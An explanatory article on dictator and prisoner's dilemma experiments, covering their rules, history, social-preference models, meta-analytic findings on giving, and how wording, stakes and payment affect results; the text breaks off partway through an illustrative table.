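# Dictator and prisoner's dilemma games as measures of altruism and cooperation, and how the wording of the choice changes the results

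## The two games and what they are used to measure

Economists and psychologists use the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma, two short decision tasks with money at stake, to study how people treat strangers. In the dictator game, one person divides a sum between herself and someone who has no say. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people decide at the same time whether to give something up for each other's benefit. Researchers usually treat the first as a measure of altruism and the second as a measure of cooperation. Someone who cared only about her own earnings would give nothing in either game, yet many people give something in both. Researchers have long asked how much people give, whether that predicts their behavior elsewhere, and whether the answers depend on how the experimenter words the choice.

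### The rules

The dictator receives a sum of money, the endowment E, and chooses how much of it, if any, to give to a recipient who starts with nothing and must accept the result. If she gives x, she leaves with E − x and the recipient leaves with x. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator game giving*, remark that "game" is hardly the right word, since only one person makes a decision. This also makes the design attractive, because the dictator does not have to guess what anyone else will do and the recipient cannot punish a stingy division.

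The prisoner's dilemma has two deciders. Each chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice, and four payoffs cover every case. A player earns:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates** | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| **She defects** | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting pays T rather than R if the other player cooperates, and P rather than S if the other player defects. Defection therefore pays more whatever the other player does (it "strictly dominates" cooperation), so a player who wants only money can choose it without predicting her partner's choice. If both players reason this way, each earns P, although each would have earned the larger sum R had both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither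 player can gain by changing her own choice alone.

Researchers often add a further condition, 2R > T + S, which makes mutual cooperation the best result for the pair taken together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives it in a slightly weaker form, with "at least" in place of "more than", and names it after Anatol Rapoport, Albert Chammah and Robert Axelrod, who used it in their work. Without the condition, T could be 50 cents, R 20, P 10 and S nothing. The first ordering would still hold, but one defector and one cooperator would earn 50 cents between them, against 40 for two cooperators. Somebody who wanted the pair to earn as much as possible would not want both players to cooperate, so "cooperation" would be an odd name for the choice.

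A simpler version uses only two numbers, b and c, where b > c. A cooperator pays c and the other player receives b, while a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. Two cooperators therefore gain b − c each, a lone defector gains b, a lone cooperator loses c, and two defectors neither gain nor lose. Because b is larger than c, these four results fall in the required order and the extra condition holds. Cooperating in this version costs c whatever the partner does. In the general game, it costs T − R against a cooperator and P − S against a defector, and these amounts can differ.

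The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example of the simple version. Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one, while Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each must decide whether to keep the cap or give it to the other, and both would rather have two caps than one. Each does better by keeping their own cap whatever the other does, but both prefer swapping to keeping their own caps. If each values their own cap at V and the other's cap at some multiple of V, then c is V and b is that multiple of V.

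### From a hundred rounds to one

Historians usually credit the dilemma to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners. In January 1950 Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row for pennies. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reports that the pair earned 40 and 65 cents. They would have earned nothing and 50 cents by always defecting, and 50 cents and a dollar by always cooperating. Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence against the equilibrium prediction. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, objected that a hundred rounds with one partner amount to a single long game, in which a player can cooperate without any goodwill, simply to get the other to cooperate later. He proposed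 rotating the partners and telling players nothing about earlier choices until the end. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) cites Rapoport and Chammah's 1965 experiments for the finding that many people cooperate in the dilemma.

The dictator game grew out of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other may reject it, leaving both with nothing. Proposers in that game often offer half, which may reflect kindness or fear of a refusal. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, removed the right to refuse. They asked 161 psychology students at Cornell University to divide $20 with an anonymous classmate, either keeping $18 and giving $2 or splitting the money evenly, and 122 of them (76%) chose the even split. The students had only these two options and a small chance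 of being paid, since the researchers drew eight pairs at random and paid only those. Because some pairs were paid, the choice was not quite hypothetical, although List (2007) describes it that way in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*.

In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) let dictators choose among finer divisions and compared the game directly with the ultimatum game. When real money was at stake, the two games produced different divisions, so a taste for fairness alone could not explain generous ultimatum offers. Dictators and recipients sat in separate rooms, and their instructions stated that $5 or $10 "has been provisionally allocated to each pair". Elizabeth Hoffman and three co-authors objected the same year that this phrase left it unclear whose money it was, which might itself encourage sharing.

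*Altruism in Experiments* (Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund, 2007) defines an altruistic act as a sacrifice that benefits others and, following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, adds that it must not need an ulterior motive to explain it. Experimenters cannot observe motives. They can only remove the selfish ones they are able to think of and see whether people still give, which is why they keep the players strangers. Outside the laboratory, a gift may improve the giver's reputation, repay a favour or prevent a quarrel. Those reasons no longer apply if the two people do not know each other's identity and will never meet again in the experiment. Repetition causes particular trouble in the prisoner's dilemma, because even a selfish player may cooperate in early rounds if she thinks her partner might be a genuine altruist whose goodwill is worth keeping. Even a single anonymous encounter does not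 remove every selfish motive, since the experimenter may still see who gave what, and some people may give for the pleasure of giving.

Researchers who use these games define altruism and cooperation by what people do. Altruism in the dictator game is giving up money so that a passive stranger has more. It is usually measured by mean giving, the average share of the endowment that dictators hand over. Cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is choosing the action that lowers the chooser's own payoff and raises the other player's, in a game where both do better if both choose it than if neither does. It is measured by the cooperation rate, the share of participants who make that choice. A cooperator may well be an altruist, but Andreoni and colleagues warn against assuming so, because she may have misunderstood the rules.

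### One study, two percentages

Biziou-van-Pol, Haenen and colleagues (2015), in *Does telling white lies signal pro-social preferences?*, used both games with participants from one pool, which makes their study a convenient place to see the measures at work. They recruited 1,212 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant first decided whether to tell a white lie, the main interest of the study, and then played one of the two games, chosen at random. (Nobody came to the second game fresh, in other words, and the earlier decision may have coloured the later one.)

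The 697 dictators held 20 cents each and could transfer any amount in steps of 2 cents. The 515 players of the dilemma held 10 cents each and could transfer all of it or none. The researchers doubled each player's transfer, so the other player received 20 cents. This gave the dilemma the same structure as the cap exchange. Two players who both transferred ended with 20 cents each, and two who both kept their money ended with 10. If only one transferred, that player ended with nothing and the other with 30. In the notation above, T is 30, R is 20, P is 10 and S is 0. The extra condition also holds, because 2R is 40 and T + S is 30.

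Before choosing, participants had to say which choice would earn them the most and which would earn the other person the most. A wrong answer ended the survey. This partly addresses the concern about confusion, since everyone who transferred money had just shown that they knew they would earn more by keeping it. The questions also made participants consider both people's interests immediately before deciding, which may itself have affected their choices.

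Both sets of instructions used the verb "transfer". The researchers chose it over "give" or "cooperate" because those words carry moral weight, which they wanted to minimize in the names of the actions. The wording was still not completely neutral, because dictators read that the other participant "is given nothing". This is a plain statement of the rules, but some readers might take it as a hint.

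Dictators transferred an average of 22% of their endowment (about 4.4 cents out of 20), with women giving more than men, and 35% of the dilemma players (about 180 out of 515) cooperated. These figures do not show that people cooperate more readily than they give, because the first is an average amount and the second is a share of people. The average does not show how many dictators gave anything. Every dictator might have given roughly a fifth of the money, or 44% might have given half while the rest kept everything.

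Dilemma players could transfer only everything or nothing, so the 35% cooperation rate is also the average share of the endowment they gave up. That share is still hard to compare with the dictators' share. A dilemma player who wanted to give 3 of her 10 cents had to give either all 10 or nothing, and the cooperation rate depends on which option such players chose. The games also differ in their multiplier, the number by which money handed over is multiplied before the other person receives it. It was 1 for the dictators and 2 in the dilemma, so each cent given up in the dilemma brought the recipient twice as much. As a result, dictators gave up more on average than dilemma players (4.4 cents against 3.5), but their recipients received less (4.4 cents against 7).

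The dictator game would be closer to the prisoner's dilemma if the dictator had 10 cents and could transfer all or none of it, with any transfer doubled. Even then, the recipient would start with nothing, whereas a partner in the dilemma also has 10 cents and may transfer them. Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues treat giving and cooperating as different behaviours, and cite earlier work in which virtually all altruistic people cooperated but many cooperators were not altruistic.

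### Labels, frames and take options

A label is the word or phrase that names an available action, such as "transfer". An experimenter can change the labels without changing the payoffs. Capraro and colleagues cite an experiment by Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021) in which players of the prisoner's dilemma chose either between "I cooperate" and "I cheat" or between "A" and "B", and cooperated at different rates depending on the labels. "Cheat" is loaded wording because it condemns the action it names, while "A" is meant to be neutral.

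In games about giving and taking, the frame depends on who holds the money at the start. Suppose $10 is at stake. In the give frame, the dictator holds it and may pass some to the recipient. In the take frame, the recipient holds it and the dictator may take some. Both frames allow the same divisions. For example, the dictator ends up with $6 and the recipient with $4 if the dictator passes $4 in the give frame or takes $6 in the take frame. A dictator with outcome-based preferences, who cares only about who ends up with how much, should therefore choose the same division in both. If she doesn't, her preferences may be language-based, meaning that they depend partly on the words used to describe the actions and outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, new wording may also change a player's belief about what the other player will do.

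A take option changes the possible outcomes, unlike a take frame, which only changes how the choice is worded. In the baseline version of List's experiment, both people received $5 and the dictator received another $5, which she could keep or share. She could end up with at most $10, and the other person would then have $5. In another version she could also take $1 from the other person, which made a division of $11 to $4 possible.

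## Theory: what a gift or a cooperative choice can reveal

A purely selfish player would keep everything as a dictator and defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Anyone who understands the rules and still gives or cooperates must therefore care about something besides their own earnings. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, conclude from about three decades of research that purely selfish people are a minority.

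Selfish-looking choices are harder to interpret. A defector may be selfish, or she may be willing to cooperate but expect her partner to defect. A dictator who keeps everything may care about the recipient, but not enough to give up a cent for every cent the recipient gains. To distinguish these cases, economists use a utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes by how much a person prefers them. If the person's preferences are outcome-based, the formula depends only on the final amounts of money.

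### An altruist with a fixed weight

The simplest formula adds the other person's money to her own at a fixed weight w:

U = own money + w × other's money

A selfish player has a w of zero, and a spiteful one has a negative w. *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) traces this weight to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who called it a "coefficient of effective sympathy".

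In a plain dictator game, each cent the dictator gives away lowers her utility by 1 and raises it by w, the value she places on the recipient getting that cent. She gains from giving only if w is above 1, and then she should give everything. If w is exactly 1, she is indifferent. Few people value a stranger's money above their own, so this formula can explain very little giving.

In the doubled dilemma that Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues used, a transfer costs her 10 cents and gives the other player 20, so it changes her utility by 20w − 10. She should transfer if w is above 1/2, and at exactly 1/2 she is again indifferent. Her partner's decision doesn't affect her choice, because it adds the same amount to her utility whether or not she transfers. A person with a w of 0.6 therefore keeps every cent as a dictator but cooperates in the dilemma, whatever she expects her partner to do.

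An altruist can ignore what she expects the other player to do only because cooperating costs her the same, and helps him by the same amount, whether he cooperates or defects. That wasn't true in one of the games that Charness and colleagues ran, where two cooperators earned $5 each, two defectors $2 each, a lone defector $7 and a lone cooperator $1. Cooperating with a cooperator costs her $2 and gives him $4 more, so it again requires a w of at least 1/2. Cooperating with a defector costs her $1 and gives him $5 more, so it requires a w of only 1/5. An altruist with a w of 0.3 should therefore cooperate if she expects defection and defect if she expects cooperation, which is roughly the opposite of how people usually describe fair play.

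### Disliking inequality

In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people care about the gap between their own earnings and other people's. For two players, with x₁ for her money and x₂ for the other's, the formula is:

U = x₁ − α × max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β × max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

The parameter α measures how much she dislikes being behind, and β how much she dislikes being ahead. Only one penalty can apply at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is no larger than α. They also assume that β lies between 0 and 1, because at a β of 1 she would throw away a dollar to reduce her lead by a dollar, which they find implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A person with an α of 4 would give up a dollar to reduce a richer person's payoff by $1.25.

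When a dictator passes on a cent, she loses 1 cent and her lead shrinks by 2 cents, which is worth 2β cents to her. If β is above 1/2, she should give until the split is even, since giving more would put her behind. If β is below 1/2, she should keep everything. Engelmann and Strobel (2007) point out in *Preferences over Income Distributions* that a gift between nothing and half fits the formula only if β is exactly 1/2.

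By Fehr and Schmidt's count, about 60% of dictators in the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues gave something, but less than half. Fehr and Schmidt accept that these data refute the formula in its simple form. To fix it, they let the dislike of being ahead grow faster than the lead itself. The first few cents are then worth giving up because they reduce a wide gap, while later cents reduce a gap that no longer bothers the dictator much.

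An average can hide this failure. To match behaviour in the ultimatum game, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 40% of people have a β of 0.6 and the rest have a β of 0.25 or less. In a plain dictator game, the first group would give half and everyone else would give nothing, for a mean of 20%. Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues found a mean of 22%, but this close match is not evidence that individual dictators gave either half or nothing, as the simple formula requires.

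### The dilemma as a coordination problem

In the doubled dilemma, the same formula gives these utilities to a player who dislikes inequality:

| | The other transfers | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **She transfers** | 20 | −30α |
| **She keeps** | 30 − 30β | 10 |

If she is sure that her partner will transfer, transferring leaves them with 20 cents each. Keeping her money gives her 30 and him nothing, a lead that lowers her utility by 30β. She is willing to transfer if 20 is at least 30 − 30β, that is, if β is at least 1/3. Someone with a β of 0.4 therefore keeps everything as a dictator but cooperates with a partner she trusts.

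The threshold is lower because transfers are doubled. For each cent she transfers, she loses 1 cent and the other player gains 2, so her lead shrinks by 3 cents instead of 2. With a multiplier of m, the threshold is 1/(1 + m), which is 1/2 when m is 1, as in the plain dictator game. A dictator who could give any amount and whose gifts were doubled would also start giving at a β of 1/3.

The second decider also matters because she wants to match her partner's choice. If he keeps his money, she has 10 cents if she keeps hers, whereas if she transfers it she has nothing and he has 30. Transferring is unattractive to her then for any α of zero or more. When both players have a β above 1/3 and know this about each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and both players prefer mutual cooperation. The money payoffs still form a prisoner's dilemma, but in terms of utility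 the players face a coordination problem. Fehr and Schmidt show that if only one of them has a β above 1/3, mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

This player and the altruist would choose differently in a modified dictator game where the dictator has 10 cents, can transfer all or nothing, and any transfer is doubled. An altruist with a w of 0.6 would give, as she does in the dilemma. The player who dislikes inequality would refuse however large her β, because giving would turn her 10-cent lead into a 20-cent deficit. In the dilemma, her partner can make up that deficit by transferring his own money.

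### How confident must she be?

Usually she does not know what her partner will do. Let p be the probability she assigns to his transferring. Weighting the columns of the table by p and 1 − p, she prefers to transfer when

p ≥ (α + 1/3) / (α + β)

provided that β is at least 1/3. Below that, even certainty is not enough.

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and found averages of 0.467 for α and 0.331 for β. A person with exactly those parameters would narrowly choose not to cooperate with a partner who is certain to cooperate, since keeping is worth 20.07 to her and transferring is worth 20. That difference is too small to rely on, because the range of uncertainty around the average β runs from 0.266 to 0.396 and people vary a good deal. Still, a typical β seems to lie near the point where cooperation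 becomes possible, and well below the 1/2 needed to give as a dictator.

Someone a little more averse to being ahead, with an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.4, will risk her 10 cents only if p, her confidence that her partner will cooperate, is at least 0.926. At 0.9 she defects, although she would cooperate with a partner she could count on. An observer who saw only that she gave nothing as dictator and defected in the prisoner's dilemma might well call her selfish.

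Her case is not extreme. To cooperate, anyone whose β is too low for dictator giving must be more than 83% confident that the other player will cooperate, as long as α is at least as large as β. Under the same condition, even people with a β close to 1 must be more than two thirds confident. Only 35% of the players in the experiment by Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues cooperated, so if all the players had held Fehr and Schmidt's preferences and judged the odds correctly, none should have cooperated.

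Perhaps the cooperators were too optimistic. After their players had chosen, Charness and colleagues asked them to guess how many others had cooperated, and cooperators guessed higher than defectors. That fits, although people may also just assume that others are like themselves.

The restriction on α may also be wrong. Nunnari and Pozzi found that α exceeded β in only 57 of 140 pairs of estimates, and about 40% of the estimates of α were zero or negative. A person with a negative α is glad when the other player gains, even if she already has less. With an α of −0.3 and a β of 0.4, she needs to be only one-third confident that the other player will cooperate before she does so herself, so a cooperation rate of 35% is no longer surprising.

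### The size of the total, and kindness

A negative α combined with a positive β describes somebody who cares about the total the two players earn. The total is fixed in a plain dictator game, so caring about it is no reason to give. In the doubled dilemma, every transfer adds 10 cents to the total. If she values her own money and also puts a weight t on the total, she chooses as an altruist with w = t/(1 + t) would. This w is always below 1, so she never gives in the plain game, and it reaches 1/2 when t is 1.

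Ordinary dictator games cannot separate this motive well from a dislike of inequality, because a gift usually goes from the richer person to the poorer one. Engelmann and Strobel describe a version by James Cox (2004) that separates them better. Cox gave dictators and recipients $10 each and tripled whatever the dictators sent, so any gift left the dictator with less than the recipient. Even so, 63% of dictators sent something, which altruism or concern for the total can explain but dislike of inequality cannot.

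James Andreoni and John Miller (2002) used a more flexible formula that allows for partial gifts. They varied the price of giving and fitted the formula to the dictators whose choices matched no simple rule. The parameters reported in the review by Capraro and colleagues imply that the type most concerned with the total payoff should give 28% of the endowment in the plain game and 62% when gifts are doubled. A type more concerned with the poorer person should give 38% in the plain game but only 34% when gifts are doubled, since a smaller sacrifice does as much for the recipient. The type that gives less in the plain game therefore gives more when gifts are doubled, and a single gift in the plain game does not show which of the two motives lies behind it.

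Reciprocity depends on the other player's intentions. In Matthew Rabin's model (1993), a player will sacrifice money to be kind to someone she believes is being kind to her. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium if both players care enough about kindness. A passive recipient has done nothing kind or unkind, so reciprocity gives a dictator no reason to share. David Levine (1998) instead let a player's altruism depend on how altruistic she thinks the other person is. Suppose her own altruism weight is 0.6, and she averages it with the weight she thinks he has, counting his half as much as hers. If she thinks he is as altruistic as she is, her effective weight stays at 0.6 and she cooperates in the doubled dilemma. If she thinks he is selfish, with a weight of zero, it falls to 0.4 and she defects.

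All these models assume that people choose the option that best fits their preferences, but some people use a rule of thumb. Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014), in *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, let 308 players transfer any part of 10 cents, with multipliers from 2 to 10. Of these players, 19% transferred exactly half, and the researchers found no sign that this share depended on the multiplier. Concern for the total payoff should instead lead a player to transfer everything or nothing. Reciprocity or a dislike of inequality should lead her to match whatever she expects her partner to transfer, which could be any amount.

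When asked why, about a quarter of these players said that half was fair, and 22% said they had hedged because they were unsure of their partner. Half is a natural fair share in a dictator game, but not when the other player also decides and transfers are multiplied, so the players who called it fair had probably carried over a rule of thumb. Inferring a precise β from such choices therefore requires care.

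### What a label could change

If an experimenter renames the action "transfer" as "give" without changing any payoffs, a dictator with outcome-based preferences should choose the same division, as she should when the game switches between give and take frames. This holds for every outcome-based formula above, including those that allow partial gifts. The recipient still makes no decision that the dictator would need to predict.

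In the dilemma, the new word can affect even a player who attaches no value to the word itself. The player with an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.4 defects when she is 90% sure that her partner will cooperate, and cooperates when she is 95% sure. She may therefore switch to cooperating just because she thinks "give" will make other people more willing to transfer. If her partner reasons the same way about her, the word can help them settle on one of the two equilibria. A selfish player should not react, and neither should an altruist with a fixed w in the doubled dilemma, because their best choices do not depend on what they expect their partners to do.

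Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011) used the dictator game for this reason in *Do People Care about Social Context?*. Earlier studies of games with several decision-makers usually could not show whether a new description had changed people's preferences or their beliefs about what others would do. If a label changes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, players may still care only about how much money each of them ends up with, because the label may have changed what they expect the other player to do. But if a label changes how much dictators give, and the dictators understood the payoffs equally well under both wordings, then something besides the final amounts of money must matter to them.

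## Pooled experiments: how much dictators give

To judge how much a label changes what dictators give, we need to know how much they usually give and how much that varies between experiments. In *Dictator games*, Engel (2011) pooled 620 treatments from 131 papers dated 2010 or earlier. (A treatment is one version of an experiment, run with one group of participants.) He included dictator games regardless of what the researchers were studying. The dictators included students, children, members of indigenous societies and people with Alzheimer's disease. Some divided real money, while others only said what they would do.

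The breadth is useful because researchers make different choices even about features they aren't studying. A researcher who studies anonymity, for example, still has to choose a sum of money, a kind of recipient and a way of paying people. With enough papers, a regression can estimate how each choice affects giving, even where few researchers set out to test it.

Mean giving was 28.35% of the endowment. Of the dictators, 36% gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything. The remaining 42% or so gave other amounts, which must have averaged roughly 35% of the endowment. The few who gave everything account for nearly a fifth of the mean. Fehr and Schmidt's simple formula predicts that almost everyone in a plain game will give either nothing or half, as just over half of these dictators did.

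Most later collections of experiments have similar averages. Dictators gave an average of 30.2% in Hamza Umer's 2023 meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of random payment in experiments*, and 27.5% in the ordinary dictator games covered by Flage (2024), *Taking games*. But in 24 studies with data from after the Covid-19 pandemic began, they gave about 42% on average, and about 40% when the recipients had no connection to Covid.

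### Two averages from one set of data

Engel reports a pooled mean of 28.3% under one common weighting method and 20.4% under another. Both methods give more weight to treatments with a small standard error, which measures how far a treatment's mean is likely to be off by chance.

The fixed-effect method assumes that every treatment estimates the same true mean, and weights each one by 1/s². The random-effects method allows the true means to differ, and weights each treatment by 1/(s² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of the true means. When τ² is much larger than s², all treatments get almost equal weight.

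Suppose dictators give an average of 20% in one treatment, with a standard error of 2 points, and 35% in another, with a standard error of 4 points. The fixed-effect method gives the first mean four times the weight of the second, which produces a pooled mean of 23%. If the true means have a standard deviation of 15 points across treatments, the random-effects method weights the two almost equally, which produces a pooled mean of 27.3%.

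In the real data, giving tended to be lower in treatments with small standard errors. This may be partly because choices hardly vary when nearly everyone gives nothing, which makes the standard error small and the fixed-effect weight large.

Engel estimates that differences between studies account for 97% of the variance in the treatments' means, and chance for 3%. The assumption behind the 20.4% figure therefore does not hold. The 28.3% figure is easier to defend, but it is an average over the mix of designs that researchers happened to choose before 2010, and a different mix would have produced a different number.

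The data also contained errors. Grech, Nax and Soos (2022), in *Incentivization matters*, went back to the original papers and corrected 286 of the 445 standard errors in the regression, along with 10 of the means. The most common mistake was entering the standard deviation, which measures how much individual dictators differ, instead of the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of dictators. In a treatment with 100 dictators, this makes the standard error ten times too large and cuts the fixed-effect weight to a hundredth of what it should be.

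Other errors came from scaling. One paper reported a standard error of 0.38 on an endowment of 10, which should have gone into the data as 0.038. After the corrections, larger samples had smaller standard errors, as they should, which was not true of the original data.

The corrected standard errors are lower overall, so chance probably explains even less than 3% of the variance. Most of the regression results still hold. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that Zhang and Ortmann (2014) had also found them robust in an earlier check, except for the coding of take options.

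### Features that raise or lower giving

The regression estimates how much each feature of an experiment changes mean giving when the other recorded features stay the same. The table gives these estimates in percentage points of the endowment. The second column uses the corrected data and also controls for three procedures for running the game, discussed in the next part.

| Feature | Original | Corrected |
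|---|---|---|
| The recipient is in need | +8.6 | +12.4 |
| There are several recipients | +14.8 | +11.5 |
| The recipient earned the money | +12.8 | +12.9 |
| The recipient already has money | −17.3 | −12.1 |
| The dictator earned the money | −17.4 | −17.3 |
| The recipient cannot see what share the dictator gave (per step) | −6.5 | −7.5 |

The last row has two steps, from open to optional concealment and from optional to compulsory.

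A dictator who cares only about final amounts could produce some of these effects. If she has $10 and the recipient already has $4, she reaches an even split by giving $3 instead of $5. With two recipients, an even three-way split means giving away two thirds of the money, so a higher total doesn't necessarily mean she cares more about either recipient.

The effect of earned money is harder to explain if dictators care only about outcomes. The dictator faces the same possible divisions whether she worked for the $10 or the experimenter gave it to her, yet she gives about 17 points less when she worked for it. Apparently many dictators care who has a claim to the money. Concealment also leaves the possible divisions unchanged but affects whether the recipient can tell how generous the dictator was, and some dictators seem to give partly because the recipient can tell. *Unearned endowment and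 charity recipient lead to higher donations* (Umer, Kurosaki and Iwasaki, 2022), a later meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, also finds that dictators give less when they earned the money and more when the recipient is a charity.

These comparisons are between papers that were not randomly assigned to designs, so they can be misleading. For example, in a version of the corrected regression that estimates each kind of relationship separately, dictators gave friends 17 points less than they gave members of a foreign group. This is probably because the experiments with friends differed in some way that the regression did not record, rather than because people treat their friends worse. Friends did get slightly more than friends of friends, as expected.

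### Three ways to run the same game

In the standard procedure, half the participants decide and the other half only receive, which is expensive because every decision requires a second person. Some researchers therefore have each participant give to one person and receive from another (or the same one), which Grech and colleagues call the interactive procedure. In a third procedure, called role uncertainty, everyone decides and a random draw then determines whose decisions count.

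In the interactive procedure, a gift doesn't necessarily reduce inequality. Suppose each dictator starts with $10 and the multiplier is 1. In the standard game, a dictator who keeps everything has $10 and her recipient has nothing. In the interactive procedure, everyone has $10 if everyone keeps everything. Somebody who shares in the standard game because she dislikes inequality therefore has no reason to give in the interactive procedure, unless she expects to receive something.

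So her choice depends on a belief, which the dictator game was supposed to make unnecessary. If two people give to each other and the multiplier is above 1, they are playing a prisoner's dilemma with partial cooperation.

As a result, the multiplier should matter more in the interactive game. In the standard game, a dictator who wants equality can give less when the multiplier rises. Grech and Nax had earlier predicted that in the interactive game, even moderately altruistic players would switch from giving nothing to giving everything once the multiplier was high enough.

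The pooled data point the same way. On average, giving was 4.6 points lower under the interactive procedure. When Grech and colleagues let the effect vary with the multiplier m, the estimated difference from the standard procedure became

−13.8 + 8.3m

percentage points. That is 5.5 points less giving at a multiplier of 1 and 2.8 points more at a multiplier of 2, with the change of sign at about 1.7. Under the other procedures, the multiplier had no clear effect.

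Only 5 of the 107 papers in this regression used the interactive procedure, so the exact slope is unreliable. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because in the researchers' own experiments, participants from an online marketplace gave more overall under the interactive procedure, while those in elite and representative American samples gave less.

Giving is an estimated 4.9 points lower under role uncertainty, though the evidence is weak (6 papers, significant only at the 10% level). In theory, role uncertainty shouldn't matter, because a participant's decision affects her payment only if she is drawn as the dictator, and then she faces the standard problem. Perhaps some people see the chance of being the recipient as a reason to keep the money if they are the dictator.

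### Does the amount of money matter?

Most experiments involve small sums, and people might share $5 more readily than $500. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) pooled experiments that varied the endowment and paid real money, excluding those in which participants had earned the endowment. Across 18 dictator game comparisons, the share people gave was 0.145 standard deviations smaller when the stakes were higher (95% confidence interval 0.022 to 0.269). If the standard deviation of shares in an experiment is 25 percentage points, the drop is less than 4 percentage points.

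The stakes in these experiments were not very high. The median "high" stake was $20, and in the typical comparison the larger endowment was 4.5 times the smaller one. The effect seemed to grow with this ratio. The fitted line implies an effect of 0.44 standard deviations for a hundredfold difference, or 11 points on the same assumption. A $20 endowment is a hundred times the 20 cents used by Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues, so this would suggest that people look somewhat more generous when the stakes are very small.

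But little data supports the line at that end. Its two comparisons of a hundredfold difference come from one experiment in Bangladesh, with 45 people in each. Giving dropped by a very large amount in one and, if anything, rose slightly in the other.

In *Pay a lot to a few instead of a bit to all!*, Mitani and Hanaki (2025) varied the stakes within a single experiment. They asked 1,341 Japanese adults to share an amount from ¥100 to ¥10,000 (roughly $1 to $100 in purchasing power) with the children's charity UNICEF. Among participants whose payment was certain, mean giving fell from 34% of ¥100 to 18% of ¥1,000, though UNICEF still received more per person from the larger amount, about ¥180 against ¥34. A drop this large may not carry over to the ordinary game, where the recipient is a stranger from the same participant pool rather than a charity.

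### Real money, a chance of money, or none

Economists usually insist on real payment because generosity costs nothing in a hypothetical game. In the early dictator experiments, people gave less when the money was real. Engel's regression found no clear effect of real payment, but the corrected regression did. Paying for every choice lowered giving by about 8 points compared with hypothetical choices. The estimated reduction from paying for a random selection was about 5 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

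Random payment comes in two forms, which the regression combined. An experimenter may pay every participant for only one of several choices, or pay only some of the participants. Umer's 2023 meta-analysis separated the two and found no systematic difference between either form and paying everyone in full. But Mitani and Hanaki point out that only 12 of its observations, about 3%, came from experiments that paid only some participants. The meta-analysis could easily have missed a real difference for that form.

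In their own experiment, the size of the endowment affected giving more than the chance of receiving it. When the money was hypothetical, mean giving fell from 37% of ¥100 to 16% of ¥10,000. At that highest stake, people with a 1% chance of real payment gave more, 23%, whereas economists usually expect people to give less when the money may be real.

Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, found the usual pattern only at the higher of their two stakes. They asked 1,195 people in Britain to divide £1 and assigned each to certain payment, a one-in-ten chance of payment or no payment. Giving did not differ significantly between the three groups. In a smaller replication with £5, participants with certain payment were more selfish than those in the £1 experiment, while giving in the other two groups hardly changed.

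They then ran another experiment to test how participants understood the instructions. Among those who read that the payments were "hypothetical", only about 30% understood that no real money was involved. When the instructions instead asked people to imagine the situation, about 10% did. Many people making supposedly hypothetical choices may therefore have thought the money was real, which could explain why comparisons with real payment differ from study to study. The result also shows that an ordinary word in the instructions can fail to convey a basic rule of the game.

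In *How do monetary incentives affect the measurement of social preferences?*, Fehr, Senn and colleagues found that neither real payment nor the size of the stakes had much effect in a general population sample. The study was a registered report, meaning that reviewers assessed its design before the data were collected. Participants could pay to raise or lower another person's earnings, so the task was broader than a dictator game. Together, the newer experiments give no reason to discard results from small or hypothetical stakes, but they do suggest comparing two wordings only under the same payment rule.

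### The same mean from different people

Mean giving can fall because fewer people give or because givers hand over less. Engel separated the two using "hurdle" models, which analyze the decision to give anything separately from the choice of how much to give.

In the Japanese experiment, the share of people who gave nothing barely changed when the guaranteed payment rose from ¥100 to ¥1,000 (43% and 44%). Among those who gave, the average gift fell from about 60% of the endowment to 32%, mainly because far fewer people gave everything (22% at the lower stake and 3% at the higher). The overall mean therefore fell almost entirely because gifts were smaller, not because fewer people gave, which the mean alone would not show.

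Different patterns of giving can also produce the same mean. Mean giving in the same experiment was 30% both with a one-in-five chance of ¥500 and with a one-in-ten chance of ¥1,000, but 10% of people gave exactly half in the first case and 30% did in the second.

The extreme cases are easy to construct. Take three groups of 100 dictators, each with $10:

| | Give nothing | Give $2.80 | Give $5 | Give $10 | Mean giving | Standard deviation |
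|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 28% | 0 points |
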